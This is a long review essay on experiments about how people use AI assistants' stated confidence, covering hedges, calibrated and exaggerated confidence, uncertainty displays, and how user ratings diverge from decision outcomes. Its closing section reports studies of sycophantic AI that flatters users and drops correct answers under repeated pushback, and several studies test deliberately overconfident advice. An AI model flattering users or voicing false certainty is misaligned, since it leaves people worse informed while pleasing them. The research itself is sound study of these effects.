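Two groups can lose the same number of points for different reasons. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these losses using the cases where a participant's own answer differs from the AI's. The analyst counts how often participants adopt the AI's answer in these cases, then calculates the best score anyone could get while adopting it equally often. The gap between the benchmark and that best score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between that best score and the participants' actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

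The same split works for accepting and checking answers. The first three groups in this table each lose 372 points per 100 questions.

| | "95%" answers accepted (of 60) | "50%" answers accepted (of 40) | Total accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies too much | 60 | 12 | 72 | 10.2 | 372 |
| Relies too little | 57 | 0 | 57 | 5.7 | 372 |
| Relies at the wrong times | 57.6 | 2.4 | 60 | 6.6 | 372 |
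| Ideal user | 60 | 0 | 60 | 6 | 360 |

If an evaluator recorded only how often people accepted the assistant's answers, the third group would seem to have behaved perfectly. If the evaluator instead counted overreliance (wrong answers that people followed), the second group would look better than the ideal user. Neither measure includes what people lose by checking answers unnecessarily.

Guo and colleagues show how such counts have led researchers to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow it more. Yet most of their errors come from accepting its wrong answers, which suggests they should follow it less. Both findings can occur together if people follow the AI about as often as they should but can't tell when it is wrong. In one experiment with questions from the American law school admission test,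 participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but correcting this alone would have helped them very little. Nearly all their loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. A general warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed that, but having the AI express confidence that varied with the difficulty of the question might have.

Self-reported trust is even less closely tied to the payoff, since all three groups in the table could rate their trust in the assistant at four out of five. Wu and colleagues cite surveys of research on uncertainty displays. The surveys found that most studies relied on self-reports or on how accurately people read the display, and that these measures may have an unclear or even inverse relationship with how well people use the information. Agreement with the AI has the same weakness outside the laboratory. In the trial of personal advice, most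 people followed the AI but had no lasting gain in well-being.

### Common faults

Many studies give participants no financial reason to decide well. Of the 97 papers that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, 41 mentioned only a fixed payment and eight didn't mention payment at all. Checking an answer takes effort, and participants on fixed pay lose no money by accepting a wrong one, so they may check less than they would in real life. But bonuses don't always change behaviour. One study in the review found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake had no effect on trust over the limited range it tested.

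Researchers who pay bonuses mostly base them on accuracy, which usually weights all errors equally and doesn't account for the effort of checking. A participant who checked all 100 of Assistant E's answers would be 100% accurate but lose 600 points. The ideal user would accept six wrong answers and lose only 360.

Another fault is to use an unrealistic share of wrong answers. Researchers who want plenty of errors to study might choose questions so that half of the assistant's answers are wrong. If each check loses 6 points and each error loses 20, the best simple rule is then to check everything, which loses 600 points, while accepting everything loses 1,000. In ordinary use, where E is wrong 20% of the time, the best simple rule is to accept everything, so the experiment would reward a habit that wastes users' time. It would also mislead participants if the researchers told them the assistant's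 usual accuracy. Hullman and colleagues found this mismatch between stated and actual accuracy in several studies.

An experiment that compares hedges with percentages also needs a group that works without AI, to show whether either is better than no AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of AI help as the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. For example, a doctor might count a test result twice by adding it to an AI recommendation that already took it into account. If the penalty is larger than the added value, the doctor would decide better alone.

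The AI's accuracy on its own is also useful to record, because people can do better with AI help and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

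## Whether stated uncertainty improves people's decisions

In some experiments, people made better decisions when they could see how uncertain a forecast or an AI answer was. In others, this information made no measurable difference, and in one, people did better when researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence. The experiments differ in how often the AI was wrong and in what participants could do when they doubted it, which probably explains much of the variation in results.

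### Weather decisions

Psychologists ran experiments of this kind with weather forecasts before AI assistants were in common use. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reported that stating the uncertainty improved people's decisions and reduced the harm from inaccurate forecasts. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes an experiment in which 304 students managed an American town's winter roads. On each of 120 simulated days, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if it froze. The cost-loss ratio was one-sixth, so the best rule was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. Students earned a real dollar for every $1,000 above $24,000 they had left at the end.

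Everyone saw a single temperature, such as 35°F, and a control group saw nothing else. One group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and another saw it as a number of days out of 100. A third group received a recommendation to salt or not, which followed the 17% rule exactly. LeClerc scored each choice by its expected cost. The table shows how much more students lost per day, on average, than they would have with the best possible choices. It covers students who started with the more accurate forecasts.

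| | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Days out of 100 | $89 | $320 |
| Recommendation only | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |

Percentages and frequencies cut the avoidable loss by about a third. The recommendation had no statistically clear effect, although following it every day would have eliminated that loss. Students also trusted forecasts more when they included a percentage or frequency.

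But the students who saw probabilities did not follow the threshold rule. When the chance of freezing was between 10% and 23%, the percentage group wasted salt less often than the control group (10% compared with 30%), but more often failed to salt when they should have (65% compared with 51%). Students who said they used a percentage threshold put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the best value. Of the 155 students who saw a percentage or frequency, only two mentioned weighing the cost of the salt against the penalty. Stated uncertainty can therefore help people even when they don't follow the cost-loss model.

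The benefit also depended on the order of the forecasts. Among students who started with the less accurate forecasts, every group did about equally well, even after the forecasts improved. The probabilities were reliable throughout, so a run of large misses seems to have been enough to stop people from using them well. Grounds (2016) notes in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* that it was also unclear whether all users could benefit equally from probabilities.

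### Hedges in AI answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in answers from an AI search engine. In September 2023, they asked 404 people eight difficult yes/no medical questions. The AI's answers came from the July 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose questions so that half of these answers were wrong. Participants could also use any other source. Everyone received $5, and the paper mentions no bonus for accuracy.

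A control group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The last group had no AI.

| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
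| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges clearly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. General hedges had effects in the same direction, but too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement came from questions the AI got wrong. On those, only 33% of the control group's answers were correct, compared with 65% for people without AI.

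Even with first-person hedges, people using AI did no better than people without it. Those without AI drew on their own internet searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the control group. They also took less time per question, 1.6 minutes compared with the control group's 2.1.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, and the hedges could not help users decide which answers to check. In the first-person group, accuracy was almost the same on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%), and both were well above the control group's 63.9%. The hedges seem to have worked mainly as a general warning that this AI was unreliable, which made people more careful even with answers without hedges. The warning also made people less willing to use the system.

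Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested hedges that did carry information. They first showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to 106 questions about obscure capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on about 90% of the answers that opened with certainty and chose to look up about 90% of those that opened with a hedge. A plain opening such as "The answer is" had almost the same effect as an explicit claim of certainty. When the researchers put ordinary questions to nine models released by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic up to 2023, most answers were plain, and only about 5% expressed any confidence or doubt.

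The researchers then turned the task into a game of 50 rounds, with 25 new players for each version. Players now saw the full answer and learned the result after each round. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero if they looked the answer up instead. Half of the answers were wrong, so players who always relied on the AI or always looked answers up would finish with zero, and scoring higher required telling correct answers from wrong ones.

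In the calibrated version, every correct answer came with a confident phrase and every wrong one with a hedge. Players made the right choice 97% of the time. They followed the phrases fairly closely from the start, and after about 20 rounds they relied on nearly all the confident answers and almost none of the hedged ones.

In the overconfident version, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds came with confident phrases. Two-thirds of the confident answers in those rounds were still correct, so relying on one gained a player a third of a point on average. An ideal player who had only the phrases to go on would have relied on every confident answer and been right in 15 of the 20 rounds, or 75%. The actual players made the right choice 76% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe them as relying too much on the AI, but this comparison means that the assistant's wording caused the early losses,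 rather than the players' judgement.

The later rounds are better evidence of harm to people's judgement. In the last 30 rounds, the phrases again matched the answers perfectly, but players made the right choice only 86% of the time. They relied on hedged answers slightly more often than people in the first task had (9%, compared with 3%). That accounts for only a minority of their mistakes, so most of the rest must have come from looking up confident answers that were correct. Five confident errors did more lasting damage than five unnecessary hedges, at least over 30 rounds. When the assistant instead hedged five correct answers early in the game, players made the right choice 66% of the time at first but 98% later.

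The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which raises the averages. The game's hedges were also perfect, so its results are an upper limit on what wording can achieve. When Zhou and colleagues prompted the 2023 models to express their certainty on multiple-choice exam questions, 53% of the confident answers and 32% of the hedged ones were correct. In the game, a player who relied on confident answers of that quality would gain 0.06 points each time on average, compared with a full point in the calibrated version.

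### Experiments that found little or no benefit

Villavicencio and colleagues based their 2026 study of 192 people on Kim and colleagues' design. The answers to its eight medical questions came from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and half of them were again wrong. The four groups of 48 participants differed in how much detail they saw about the model's uncertainty. One group saw none, and another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's reasoning with a percentage for each step, and the last saw individual words shaded red according to how uncertain the model was when it produced them.

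| Uncertainty shown for | Answered correctly | Agreed with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| The whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Each step of reasoning | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Individual words | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. With 384 answers per group, the margin of error on each difference is roughly seven points, if we treat every answer as independent. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but a gain as large as the nine points from first-person hedges looks unlikely for any of these displays.

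Some of the displays did change how people behaved. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because the unshaded words looked more trustworthy. People who saw a diagram with a percentage for each step opened the linked sources on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

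One reason the percentages didn't help may be that they were poor guides to accuracy. The researchers wanted to show people what current methods produce, so they didn't select answers on which the model's uncertainty was informative. Several participants noticed that the stated certainty didn't match the quality of the answers. Participants' checks also failed quite often. One person who reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident in the results got half of them wrong.

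Participants may also have been sceptical from the start, and users who already expect errors learn less from a general warning. Without any uncertainty display, participants accepted about half of the AI's wrong answers, compared with about two-thirds in the control group of the 2023 experiment. The comparison is rough because the later study recruited people with degrees and put a search panel beside each answer.

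In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied users' willingness to admit uncertainty. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The AI advice came from StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash model, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

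In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a replication with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The later experiments added payoffs for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment with payoffs | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
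|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs explained once | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder with every question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Reminder, and advice shown automatically | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing. The averages in the table imply that people without AI lost 3 to 8 cents in total, while those with AI lost 36 to 39 cents. When AI was available, payoffs made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but most of the gap remained. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rating among people not offered payoffs was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

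Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants could discover that only by spotting the mistakes themselves. With these payoffs, people should answer whenever they think they are more than 50% likely to be right, and someone used to chatbots that are usually correct could reasonably have expected the advice to meet that threshold. Hullman and colleagues identified this problem in underspecified experiments. Stronger evidence of poor judgement comes from the groups without payoffs, where people with AI gave correct answers 9% of the time and those without it 27%. Some people with AI must have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right.

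The researchers varied access to advice but not how the advice expressed uncertainty, so their results don't show whether hedges would have helped or what would have happened if the assistant had abstained. But people rarely kept their own doubts once they had an answer, and hedges would have to overcome that tendency.

### Whether exaggerated confidence can help

Calibrated confidence is best for an ideal user, but real users may give it too little weight. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to correct for this. Participants made 32 choices between two options in one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities from photographs, detecting sarcasm or guessing incomes from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then revise. Higher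 confidence raised their pay if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong. They did not learn the correct answers during the task.

The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, and its stated confidence was roughly calibrated. The 246 people in the data adjusted their answers only about half of the time. The researchers used these data to train a model that predicted when people would adjust and by how much. They then searched for the change to the advice's stated confidence that would most improve people's final answers. The best change kept the recommended option the same but made even the weakest recommendations sound fairly confident.

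Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited about 50 new participants for each task and showed half of them the exaggerated advice and half the original. The exaggerated advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated the experiment with British participants, accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities than with the original advice. They accept that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use.

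Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) reached a different result with a similar task in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three choices, then showed them an AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and let them revise their answers. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

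| Average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An overconfident AI made people adopt more wrong suggestions, and an underconfident AI made them reject more correct ones. Only 26% of those who used the overconfident AI and 29% of those who used the underconfident AI correctly described its confidence as too high or too low.

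In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave feedback during a practice phase. About three-quarters of participants in the miscalibrated groups now recognised the miscalibration. But they also lost trust in the AI's suggestions, including the correct ones, and their results did not significantly improve. An ideal user could have adjusted the percentages by ten points, but participants seem to have taken the miscalibration as a reason to doubt the AI in general.

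The accuracy of the advice may explain why exaggeration helped in one study and hurt in the other. When a question has only two options and a person disagrees with the AI, exactly one of them is right. In the painting task, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice was right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, the advice would be right in about 84% of disagreements, so almost anything that made people follow it more would help. For sarcasm, the figures were 73% and 78%, and the advice would be right in only about 57% of disagreements. Vodrahalli and colleagues did find larger gains for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI was wrong 30% of the time, so extra trust led to more errors.

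Useful advice from an AI can also improve people's forecasts even when the AI states its confidence badly. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six future events and paid them $5, with a chance to earn another $100 for accuracy. One group could consult a leading language model of the time, instructed to follow the methods of unusually accurate human forecasters. Another group used a version instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. Both groups' forecasts were 24–28% more accurate than those of a control group that had a weaker model.

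The overconfident assistant may still have helped less than the careful one. In an analysis that left out one question with extreme results, it improved accuracy by 29%, while the careful one improved it by 41%. The control group's model gave no numerical forecasts, so the experiment compares whole assistants and doesn't isolate the effect of stated confidence. People could also question the assistant and disagree with it, which may have limited the harm from its overconfidence.

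### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that varied how an AI expressed confidence while keeping its answers the same.

| Experiment | AI answers wrong | How researchers set the stated confidence | Feedback after each decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 50% | Hedges placed at random | No | First-person hedges helped |
| Zhou and colleagues, calibrated game | 50% | Hedges on wrong answers only | Yes | Nearly perfect choices |
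| Villavicencio and colleagues | 50% | The model's own uncalibrated estimates | No | No clear change in accuracy |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 10–22% | Calibrated or exaggerated | No | Exaggeration helped |
| Li and colleagues, first experiment | 30% | Calibrated, or off by 10 points on average | No | Calibrated was best |

Random hedges and exaggerated confidence probably both helped by pushing people towards the better source of answers. The people who answered medical questions without AI got 74% right, while the AI got 50% right, so a warning that pushed people towards their own research improved their results. In the exaggeration experiment, the advice was better than the participants' own judgment, so pushing them towards the advice improved their results too. In Guo and colleagues' terms, both treatments reduced the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. Neither gave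 people new information about which answers were wrong, so they still had to work out for themselves when to follow the AI.

This benefit can become a harm when the AI is wrong less often. In the group with first-person hedges, people's accuracy was 8.4 points higher on the AI's wrong answers when those answers were hedged, and 3.0 points lower on its correct answers. If those figures hold for other assistants, placing hedges at random would lower people's accuracy whenever the assistant was wrong less than about 26% of the time. For general hedges, which made people reject more correct answers, the break-even point is about 43%. These are rough estimates because they come from an exploratory analysis and leave out the fact that hedges also made people more careful with unhedged answers. They do suggest that a result from an AI that was wrong half the time doesn't justify adding hedges to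 a much more accurate assistant.

Hedges that track errors don't have this weakness, because they lead people to check wrong answers without discouraging them from using correct ones. People can follow such hedges well, as the calibrated game shows, but the actual wording of 2023 models suggests that real hedges may carry little information about errors. The uncertainty displays in the 2026 medical study probably failed partly for this reason. An informative signal also helps only if people can act on it. Salt always kept the road clear, and looking up a capital city always avoided the penalty, but the medical questions were hard to answer even with a search engine. Villavicencio and colleagues had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much better their participants could have done by ignoring it. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people could recognise doubtful answers without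 knowing enough to replace them.

People who already know something about a subject may also rely less on the AI's wording. Someone who recognises a city from its skyline can reject a confident wrong answer, while someone who has never heard of Palau can judge an answer about it only by how confident the AI sounds. Stated confidence should therefore matter most when users know little about a subject but have a reliable way to check the answer.

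Feedback helped players learn to use the calibrated phrases almost perfectly within 20 rounds, but it also exposed the five overconfident errors that made them warier for the rest of the game. The students who began with poor temperature forecasts had a similar experience, although the forecasts' probabilities were reliable throughout. Outside the laboratory, people may never find out whether an answer was right, and those who do are more likely to notice a confident error that harmed them than an unnecessary hedge.

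Most of these studies measured success by counting correct answers, which makes exaggerated confidence look good whenever the AI is more accurate than its users. Participants in the exaggeration experiment couldn't pay to check the advice, so the results don't show the kind of harm Assistant E caused when its overconfidence led users to skip worthwhile checks.

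## Where users' ratings and their results part

If the answers people rated highest also helped them most, an evaluator could collect ratings and skip the slower, more expensive decision experiment. Checking whether this is true requires a study that measures both ratings and decisions. Only some such studies varied how the AI expressed uncertainty. Others varied its explanations, its style of advice or how readily it agreed with the user, so their results apply only indirectly to stated confidence.

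### Explanations and styles of advice

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation and did not vary uncertainty. Participants judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each plate and was right 75% of the time. It explained its recommendation either by showing four plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Each of the 65 participants worked with both kinds of explanation.

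Afterwards, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, 65% trusted it more and 68% found it more helpful. When the recommendation was right, people answered 81% of the questions correctly with lists and 78% with example plates, a difference that could be due to chance. When it was wrong, they answered 48% correctly with lists and 63% with examples. On one plate, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which people could spot by comparing the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists demanding to check and so just accepted the recommendation.

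Overall accuracy was about the same with either explanation because the AI was usually right. If these averages hold elsewhere, the examples would be the better choice when the AI is wrong more than about 17% of the time. The ratings were a better guide to whether the AI should explain itself at all. People who saw either kind of explanation rated the AI more helpful than people who saw only its recommendation, and they were also more accurate (74% compared with 68%).

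Researchers often replace the real decision with an easier proxy task, such as predicting what the AI will decide. When 183 other people predicted the AI's decisions about the same plates, 62% preferred the examples, and accuracy was 64% with both kinds of explanation. An evaluator who relied on the proxy task would have expected users to prefer the examples and missed how much harder the lists made it to notice errors. Preferences also changed when 11 people made the real decision while thinking aloud, with eight preferring the examples. Buçinca and colleagues think talking made them study the explanations more closely. Paid annotators who compare two answers line by line may likewise prefer different wording from users in the middle of a task.

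Buçinca and colleagues review earlier experiments on decision aids, which also found that self-reports could mislead. In one, people who felt more confident about their performance tended to do worse. In another, people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when truthful explanations revealed the bias.

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, July 2026) varied the style of an AI's advice in a fact-checking task. The study asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true. Participants gave a first verdict, could then ask for advice in one of eight styles, and learned whether their final verdict was correct. Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it.

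Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, the largest gain in the paper's main comparison, but ranked only third in preference. (Elsewhere the paper puts a plain statement of the evidence first for accuracy, and participants ranked that style even lower.) The third-place ranking means little, because the ranks of the four middle styles did not differ clearly. Participants clearly preferred the style that buried the relevant fact among tangential details. One praised its "quick and uncomplicated format", but it raised accuracy by 10 points, which could be due to chance.

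The least popular style gave people competing interpretations and left them with questions. For the claim that the baseball player Ty Cobb was born in Atlanta, it raised the question of whether his birthplace, Narrows, was part of Atlanta or a separate town. Participants found this style confusing, and it didn't clearly improve their accuracy, so their dislike seems reasonable. Users may also dislike hedges that raise a doubt without giving them a way to settle it.

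These results are only suggestive. Each style covered five claims, and no claim appeared in more than one style, so some styles may have had easier claims. Two of the researchers wrote most of the advice by hand. Because 26 of the 40 claims were false, any style that made people suspicious could raise their scores without helping them tell true claims from false ones. This may be why advice containing deliberate absurdities raised accuracy by 18 points.

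### Ratings of displayed uncertainty

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that did vary uncertainty. The researchers asked 120 people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between pairs of sport utility vehicles (SUVs). The better vehicle had more cargo space for its length. Everyone used a search tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which was usually right about the first two pairs but often wrong about the third.

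One group saw plain answers. A second group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw the remaining measurements in green. The table shows how often people chose correctly on the third pair and their average ratings at the end.

| Highlighting | Chose correctly | Search experience (out of 5) | Reliability (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
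| None | 26% | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Highlighting doubled users' accuracy, but their ratings fell by amounts that could be due to chance. An evaluator who compared average ratings would have chosen the version without highlighting, while one who tested the differences for significance would have found no clear preference.

The highlighting worked by prompting people to search again. Among those who asked for the whole comparison in their first search, 15 of 31 with highlighting made a useful follow-up search on the third pair, compared with 2 of 19 without it. Conditions favoured the warning because the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every search except the first one about the third pair, so searching again usually fixed the problem. A less informative warning would have caused the same extra work with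 less benefit.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026), by contrast, the best-rated display also produced the most accurate decisions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave students ten visual puzzles and paid them for each correct answer. The AI's suggestions were right for six of the puzzles. Some students saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the image or the AI's probability for each possible answer. The probabilities got the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, and the students who saw them were the most accurate, at 60.5%. However, the other groups with AI help scored at least 53.5%, and these differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Of the differences in ratings, only the one for clarity was statistically significant.

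Another group of students answered questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), again with an AI that was right six times out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Understanding (out of 5) | Clarity (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 |

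The AI-written explanations ranked first on every measure. Students who saw probabilities did poorly here, about the same as those who saw only the AI's answer (48.5%). One likely reason is that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. For the visual puzzles, a different model produced the probabilities and often spread them across several answers. The students' lower ratings for understanding may mean that they noticed the probabilities weren't helping, though their trust ratings don't fit that pattern. Twenty students per group is too few to establish how closely ratings and accuracy agree in general.

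The difference between these two studies may come from what the displays required of people. The students could read a probability and move on, whereas a red number prompted the car shoppers to search again. An effective warning often creates extra work for the user, and that work affects ratings of the overall experience. It probably affects ratings of clarity less.

People's confidence in their own answers is a poor substitute for either their ratings or their results. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered puzzles before seeing the AI's suggestion, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. The suggestion raised their accuracy from 37% to 50% without making them more confident. The explanation made them more confident but barely changed their accuracy, which was about 49%.

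### Preferences for confident human advisers

People often assume that a human adviser who seems more confident knows more, according to a review of earlier research in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023). They also tend to prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily find out how accurate the advisers are.

Their earlier research suggests that this preference depends on how advisers express doubt. In the 11 studies in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events and either rated it or chose between two advisers. They judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a numerical probability, or for saying one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing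 between advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice included uncertainty. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when confident advisers added "probably".

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people follow such advice when money is at stake. In one study, participants predicted the total points in American football games. They then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45 points, and chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's for a bonus. Some also learned that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Adding a range made people more likely to choose the adviser's prediction in 11 of 12 studies, which had 17,615 participants in total, although some of the increases were not statistically significant.

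The range had this effect whether the advice was good or bad, so users' willingness to follow advice is no better evidence that the advice helps than a favourable rating is.

These findings suggest that developers of AI assistants could avoid some of the conflict between ratings and value by choosing how the assistant expresses uncertainty. Users who dislike "I'm not sure, but" may accept "about 70% likely", which also gives them a number to compare with their own threshold. Their reaction is harder to predict for factual questions. Everyone knows that the result of a football game is uncertain, but a shopper who asks whether a battery fits may expect the assistant to know, and may take "70%" as a sign that it hasn't looked hard enough.

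### Agreement and flattery

Researchers have also compared ratings and results for sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. This is only indirect evidence about how AI systems communicate uncertainty, because an assistant can agree tentatively or disagree with certainty. But flattery and false certainty can both please users when they rate an answer while leaving them worse informed.

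Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on conflicts between people, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a written scenario and read an AI's response. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. In both, participants rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality than critical ones, and were 13% more inclined to use the flattering AI for similar questions. After flattering responses, they were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% for the scenarios and 10% for their own conflicts.

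Those results show what people intended to do, not what they later did. In the live conversations, the critical AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compared flattery with disapproval, not with balanced advice. Nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

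In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) of Duke University compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. The researchers then tested how often each version still gave the correct answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a different one.

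Naveed and Fain had 200 participants talk to one of the versions about topics such as a four-day working week. Another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Discussions after which users changed their opinion rating | Average gain in writing score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 36% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 60% | 38% | 0.29 |
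| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 36% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 39% | 0.24 |

The objective version was the most accurate under pressure but the least satisfying to talk to. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. Participants also found it less respectful than any other version.

However, the four versions did not differ significantly in writing quality or in how often people changed their opinions. The discussion topics had no correct answers, and the simulated challenges were in a separate test that participants never saw. Ratings therefore diverged from the model's accuracy, but the study found no matching difference in users' results. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its judgement.

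People became less sure of their opinions in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% for the version without special instructions, though the evidence for an overall effect was weaker. Losing confidence can help someone who began too certain, and it may also be part of why the conversations were less satisfying.

Some evidence suggests that a chatbot can favour users' initial views without making their decisions worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (March 2026), Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as estimating a tax bill, investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to their decision. The ordinary chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it moved the decisions of people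 with opposite leanings closer together and slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected such a chatbot to push people further apart.

The researchers also tested a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, it did not bring people's decisions closer together. Users rated it slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points) than the ordinary one, and were no more eager to use it again. In this experiment, users therefore put little or no pressure on developers to add more flattery. Tests of 102 other models found that all were sycophantic, with no clear upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

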